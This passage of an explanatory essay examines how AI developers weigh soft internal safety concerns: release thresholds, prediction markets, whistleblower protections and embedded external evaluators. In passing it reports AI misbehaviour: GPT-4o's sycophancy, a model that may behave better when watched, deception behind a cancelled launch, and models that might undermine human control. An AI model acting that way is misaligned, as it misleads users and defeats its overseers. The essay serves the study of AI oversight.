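In the earlier example, a delay that cost 20 prevented harm of 100, so it made sense if the chance of a flaw was above 20%. Suppose a competitor is about to release a model with the same flaw, and half the harm would happen even if the first company waited. The delay now prevents harm of only 50, and the threshold rises to 20/50 = 40%. If losing customers also doubles the cost of delay, the threshold rises to 40/50 = 80%. Leaders who correctly put the risk at 42% would then release the model on time. If the competitor's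 leaders reason the same way, both companies will release on time, even if each would prefer that both wait.

OpenAI's executives may have reasoned this way about the emails on monitoring. If so, better evidence would have changed their decision only if it raised the estimated risk above the higher threshold.

### When precaution removes the evidence

Selling shares in expectation of lower profits does not usually cause profits to fall or prevent them from falling, so the next earnings report still shows whether the trader was right. An AI developer that acts on a safety concern, however, may prevent the harm that would have confirmed it.

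Suppose two engineers independently review each of 10,000 models. As before, 2% of the models are flawed, and each engineer objects to 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If both object, the company delays the release and fixes any flaw. Otherwise it releases the model as it is, and every flawed model released this way causes visible harm.

| Objections | Models | Flawed when reviewed | Harmful after release |
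|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,970 | 32 (0.4%) | 32 (0.4%) |
| One | 1,860 | 96 (5.2%) | 96 (5.2%) |
| Two | 170 | 72 (42%) | 0 |

A manager who looked only at what happened after release would conclude that the models with two objections were the safest, and might stop delaying them. Tests of the original versions would reveal the mistake.

Rare disasters also give little feedback when a company takes no precautions. Suppose managers think each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, but the true chance is 1%. After 20 releases, there is still an 82% chance that nothing has gone wrong. Twenty safe releases are only 1.2 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the true one, so they are weak evidence of which is right. A developer with five major releases a year needs four years to make 20, while an investor who follows 100 companies sees 400 quarterly earnings reports in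 one year.

### Prediction markets inside companies

The nearest substitute for a share price inside a company is a prediction market. Employees trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 54 cents suggests a probability of about 54%. The market gives the company a visible running estimate, rewards employees who correctly disagree with it, and closes each question on a set date.

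Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a large maker of basic materials:

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals | Weekly sales and new car features | The economy and commodity prices |
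| Average squared error, compared with experts' | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The markets beat the experts at all three companies, but the comparisons are not equally convincing. Ford's experts made formal forecasts that the company used to plan production, but the sample was small, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The results at Google and Koch are statistically much stronger. However, the "experts" there had only chosen the ranges or cut-off points that employees bet on, and may have put less effort into choosing them than they would have put into a formal forecast. Cowgill had also helped to create Google's markets.

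Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. In those markets, the good outcome was overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points after allowing for other biases. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. More experienced and successful traders bet against the general biases, which had largely disappeared by the end of the period.

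In Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study, Koch's markets showed almost no bias from the start. Traders there bet on outside events, such as the price of spandex in China, that they could not influence and had little reason to make look good. Questions about a developer's own models would be more like Google's questions about project deadlines, where the bias was worst.

#### Rare events and questions that depend on the decision

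Prediction markets are harder to rely on for safety questions, because a trader who always bets against a 1% disaster will win 99 times out of 100 and look like the best forecaster in the company. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, point out that overconfident traders can do well until their first big loss, and that a company may not ask enough questions to expose them. Google's and Koch's markets also slightly underpriced outcomes that traders gave less than a 20% chance. The same error on a safety question would be dangerous because it would understate the risk, although these outcomes were things like unusual sales figures, not disasters.

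Suppose a developer asks, "Will this model cause a serious incident by June?" Traders think the chance is 42% if the company releases it, but they also see a 90% chance that managers will cancel the release. The correct price is then about 4 cents. A manager who takes this to mean the model is safe might release it.

The company could instead ask what would happen if it released the model, and cancel all bets if it didn't. But a trader who moved the price enough to stop the release would then earn nothing. Yagudin and colleagues note that people are less willing to trade on questions when their bets may be cancelled. Ford avoided this problem when it asked traders which features customers would like. It eventually showed the features to groups of customers whatever the price, so it never had to cancel a bet. A developer can't release a model it believes is dangerous just to settle a bet.

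An engineer's hunch also starts as one person's private information, and Yagudin and colleagues cite a review of experiments that found markets absorb public information much better than private information. The prizes would hardly make up for the effort of investigating a hunch, since Google's came to about $25–100 per active trader each quarter.

#### Why companies stop using them

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a prediction market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may not have wanted an early measure of failure, or they may have already known about the problems and not wanted to discourage staff.

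A prediction market at Google had at least one useful effect. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily against success. After another executive joked about the bets at a staff meeting, managers changed their plans and filled the post the next quarter. This is only one anecdote. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had wanted to choose at random which goals had markets, to test whether the markets changed project results, but Google had too few suitable goals to detect any plausible effect.

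Google's first internal prediction market ended after its main supporters left. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a second, started in 2020, where anyone could write questions but most people wrote them badly. Yagudin and colleagues advised a lending company against adopting an internal prediction market, though they were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about the reasons. They listed their own forecasting service among the alternatives.

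### Does a developer's share price help?

Anthropic has had a share price since Thursday 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, and rose as high as $114.99. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

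By 4 December the shares had traded on only 11 days, so nobody could yet measure drift over the usual 60 days. A one-day response of 1% or 2% to a safety report would also be easy to miss at first among movements as large as the first day's, when the price fell nearly 16% from its high to its close. Google and Microsoft have much longer price histories, but they sell so many other things that news about one AI model may hardly affect their shares.

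Even if investors responded perfectly to safety disclosures, the price would reflect only what a fault might cost shareholders. It would leave out harm to other people unless that harm led to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Investors might also punish a delayed release more than they reward the caution behind it. Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion at the first day's closing price, so a 1% fall would cost its shareholders about $17 billion.

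A concern that stays inside the company can hardly affect its share price. Insider trading law generally forbids an engineer who knows of a serious, undisclosed fault from selling shares before the company announces it. Some scholars have argued for relaxing such laws because insiders' trades would make prices more accurate, but others think this would encourage insiders to seek profit instead of monitoring management.

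A stock market listing can also make an internal market harder to run. A high price, visible to employees, on a contract predicting that an important model would fail might itself be inside information. For this reason, Google decided not to run markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Its employees' forecasts also moved with the share price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that after a 2% rise in Google's shares, contracts on good outcomes inside the company were priced 3–4 percentage points higher than on an average day, an effect that soon faded.

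## What could shorten the delay?

The right remedy depends on why a company is slow. If managers can't tell whether a concern is justified, a better test may help. If they believe the concern and release the model anyway, as OpenAI's executives may have done after the emails about monitoring, a test may make no difference. If staff are afraid to speak, managers may never hear the concern. AI developers adopted most of their current remedies in the past two years, and nobody appears to have measured whether any of them shortens the delay.

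### Turning a concern into a test

After withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The company already had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process.

To test whether a model is too eager to agree with people who are upset, an engineer could write 500 messages from upset people who have misunderstood something. The engineer would run the messages on both the new model and the previous one, and graders would mark every answer that endorsed the misunderstanding. If the new model endorses 20% of the misunderstandings and the old one endorsed 8%, managers have a figure that anyone at the company can reproduce. But a test of single messages would miss a model that becomes more flattering over a long conversation, even if that was what the engineer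 had noticed.

A narrow test can therefore give false reassurance. In the earlier invented example, one objection raised the chance of a serious flaw to 11%. Suppose a test fails 90% of flawed models and 2% of sound ones. If the model passes, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1%. If the test covers only half of the ways the flaw can appear, it fails 45% of flawed models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. A manager who doesn't know how narrow the test is would think a flaw was much less likely than it is.

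Tests can also miss a problem that training caused if both rely on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its user trials relied partly on the same kind of rating, so if flattery earned a thumbs-up in training, it would probably earn one in the trials too.

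Relying on tests also encourages staff to stop following up hunches and look only for faults they can count, which is the behaviour Stein warned of.

### Giving judgement formal weight

OpenAI's other main change in May 2025 was meant for cases where no good test exists. It promised to block launches because of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality could block a launch. In some cases it planned an extra trial to get direct feedback from interested users before launch.

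If managers give too little weight to soft evidence, this promise is the most direct remedy. But it doesn't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, so managers can keep it and still overrule almost any objection.

The clearest later case is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits the promise to treat deception as a reason to stop a launch. But the researchers had poor test results to point to, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the tests looked good and only the testers were uneasy. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an example of that, though it may have fixed some models before launch without disclosing it. It could settle the question by publishing how often its testers object and how it responds.

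A firmer rule might delay a release by a week after two independent objections, unless a named executive explains in writing why it should go ahead. The executive could still overrule the testers, but would have to respond to their objections.

### Asking people separately

Two testers' objections are much stronger evidence of a serious flaw if neither tester has heard the other's. A company can keep the objections independent by asking each tester, before any discussion, to write down what they noticed and how likely they think a serious flaw is. Requiring a number also means the company doesn't have to guess what a tester's silence means, although frightened testers might still give a false number.

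Some developers' published safety frameworks, which describe how they manage severe risks, contain loosely similar ideas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia interviews its engineers about early signs of risk, and that xAI says it may survey employees about important future AI developments. Such views are useful background, but deciding whether to launch a model requires a dated estimate about that model.

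Dated estimates also let a company find out whose judgement is good. A common method is the Brier score:

score = (p − x)²

where p is the probability a tester gave, and x is 1 if the flaw existed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The trouble is that serious flaws are rare. If 2% of models are flawed, a tester who ignores the model and always answers "2%" gets an average score of 0.0196. Compare a tester who is uneasy about 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, and who correctly answers 11% when uneasy and 0.9% otherwise. That tester averages 0.0186. The second tester is far more useful, but it would take well over a thousand models to tell the two apart reliably.

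A company would do better to score testers' predictions of more common events, such as whether at least 1% of users will complain about a model's tone in its first week. People who are good at predicting complaints may not be equally good at spotting a rare danger, but the company would have some evidence within a year.

Writing down estimates takes testers only a few minutes, but legal risk may be a bigger obstacle. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review showing that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly may help to prove negligence in court. A company's lawyers may therefore not want a dated record in which three employees put the chance of serious harm at 30%.

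### Channels and protection for staff

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from outside AI. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others made through the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. The hotlines let people report anonymously. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. Companies with more problems should get more complaints, which could easily have produced the opposite result.

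An earlier version of the research, with data from over 900 companies, gives an idea of the size of the effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) reports these differences for each standard deviation increase in a company's use of its hotline:

| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
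| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

These companies chose how much to promote their hotlines, so the hotlines may not have caused the difference. Heavy users were also more profitable, and in a smaller sample they had stronger corporate governance. Good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits.

The reports were also unlike most concerns about AI models. Stubben and Welch found that 54.9% were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% were about workplace safety. A manager can investigate an accusation of past harassment by interviewing witnesses, but a tester's unease about a model is about harm that may never happen. The study supports having a hotline, but it provides little evidence of how quickly managers would act on a hunch.

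#### What California law requires

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers to make AI developers more transparent. California passed such protections three months later in a law called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. They must also send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern and quarterly summaries to officers and directors.

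The monthly updates could help with one of the most common reasons people stay silent, the belief that speaking up makes no difference. They also create a dated record of how the company responded, which researchers would need to measure delay. But the timetable suits an investigation better than a launch decision. If an engineer reports a concern the day after a quarterly summary, the directors might not hear of it through this channel for three months.

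The law is also a poor fit for vague concerns. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. A designer who works on a chatbot's tone may not qualify. The official summary of the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, describes a reporting channel for employees who believe in good faith that the company has broken the law or that its activities present "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A feeling that a model is slightly off falls well short of that standard, and people who are uncertain about a concern may keep quiet because they aren't sure it qualifies.

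#### What companies promise

Stelling and colleagues also scored 12 developers' frameworks on how well they encourage staff to speak up. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25%, because its framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise to protect people from retaliation. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

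Anthropic, for example, promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the executive in charge of it, and could report that executive to the board. It has since revised the framework. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from how they treat people. Many of these promises concern breaches of the framework, so a tester who dislikes a model's tone may have no breach to report.

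In research described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, the accounting professor Ronghuo Zheng found that very large payouts to whistleblowers can discourage communication inside a company and so delay repairs.

### Outsiders with inside access

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Outsiders with that access could hear a concern before it passed through several managers, and their careers would not depend on the model's launch.

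Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto their conclusions. This goes further than the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, none of which promised to let outsiders publish their findings without interference. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

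Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe much of what was missing. It also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers are therefore in the position of Stein's head office, which must decide how far to trust a loan officer's judgement without seeing what the officer saw.

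#### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control.

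Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), make it hard for Apollo to share a hunch. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

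Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model seems to behave better when it is being watched. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't prove it in four months, the public won't hear about it. Apollo would still know where to look, and hunches may be most useful for guiding investigations in this way.

The engineer may not be able to speak privately. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees contact the assessors without prior approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Homewood and colleagues instead recommend private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous. OpenAI's rule came only weeks after it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with outsiders, so some staff may prefer not to ask for approval.

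Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

Giving outsiders more access creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Evaluators may also go easy on a company whose business they want to keep. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

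OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Everyone else would learn of the problems later, but OpenAI could fix them sooner, because a forthcoming public report gives managers a deadline.

### Software that reads everything

If investors are slow because reading takes effort, language models that can read an earnings call in seconds should make prices adjust faster. It is hard to tell from studies of drift whether this has happened. The decline that Meursault and colleagues found came before ChatGPT existed, and Wu and colleagues' data on calls ended in 2023, when investors had only just begun to use such tools. A better test would compare drift after calls that are hard for people to read with drift after easier ones, before and after the tools arrived. If the effort of reading caused the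 delay, drift should have fallen more after the hard calls.

Software of this kind could help an AI developer most when evidence is split between teams, as in the earlier example of two managers who each heard one objection. A language model that searched bug reports, launch notes and chat channels might detect that two teams had described the same fault. Somebody would still have to check whether one team had got the idea from the other.

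An engineer's remark may take only five seconds to read, and reading it faster won't help managers judge how seriously to take it. Meursault and colleagues could learn from price movements after tens of thousands of earnings calls, but a developer has no comparable record of which remarks proved right. Employees who know that software reads their messages may also move their most candid conversations elsewhere. And if the developer uses its own model to read the messages, and the concern is that this model misleads people, managers would be relying on that same model to summarize the evidence.

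### The case against acting on every concern

A company that delayed a release whenever anybody objected would catch more flaws but could easily do more harm than good. Suppose again that two engineers independently review each of 10,000 models, 200 of which have a serious flaw, and object as often as before. As in the earlier example, releasing a flawed model causes harm of 100, and a delay costs 20 but prevents that harm. The test described above, which fails 90% of flawed models, costs 1.

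| Rule | Releases delayed | Flawed models caught | Harm prevented minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay if either engineer objects | 2,030 | 168 | −23,800 |
| Delay if both object | 170 | 72 | +3,800 |
| Test if either objects, and delay if the model fails | 188 | 151 | +9,300 |

Delaying after any objection is worse than ignoring the engineers, because about 92% of the delays are unnecessary. The best of these rules is to run a test after every objection, at a twentieth of the cost of a delay. Its advantage depends on having a good test ready. If the test covers only half the ways the flaw can appear, the benefit falls to about 3,300, and the company would do slightly better to skip the test and delay whenever both engineers object.

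Delaying a release can hurt users as well as the developer's business. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5 in August 2025 because of a vague concern, people would have spent longer with GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic.

People may also object for their own reasons. Stubben and Welch note that employees who expect to lose their jobs might file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. At a developer, a team might object to a rival team's model, or someone who opposes all new models might object to each one. The more power an objection has, the more tempting this becomes. If engineers objected to 30% of sound models instead of 10%, a single objection would raise the estimated chance of a flaw from 2% to only about 4%, and managers would be right to give objections less weight.

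Managers may also tire of false alarms, much as hospital staff can stop responding to monitors that sound all day. Penalising people whose warnings prove wrong would silence useful staff. Serious flaws are so rare that even the careful engineers in the example are wrong in 89% of their objections.
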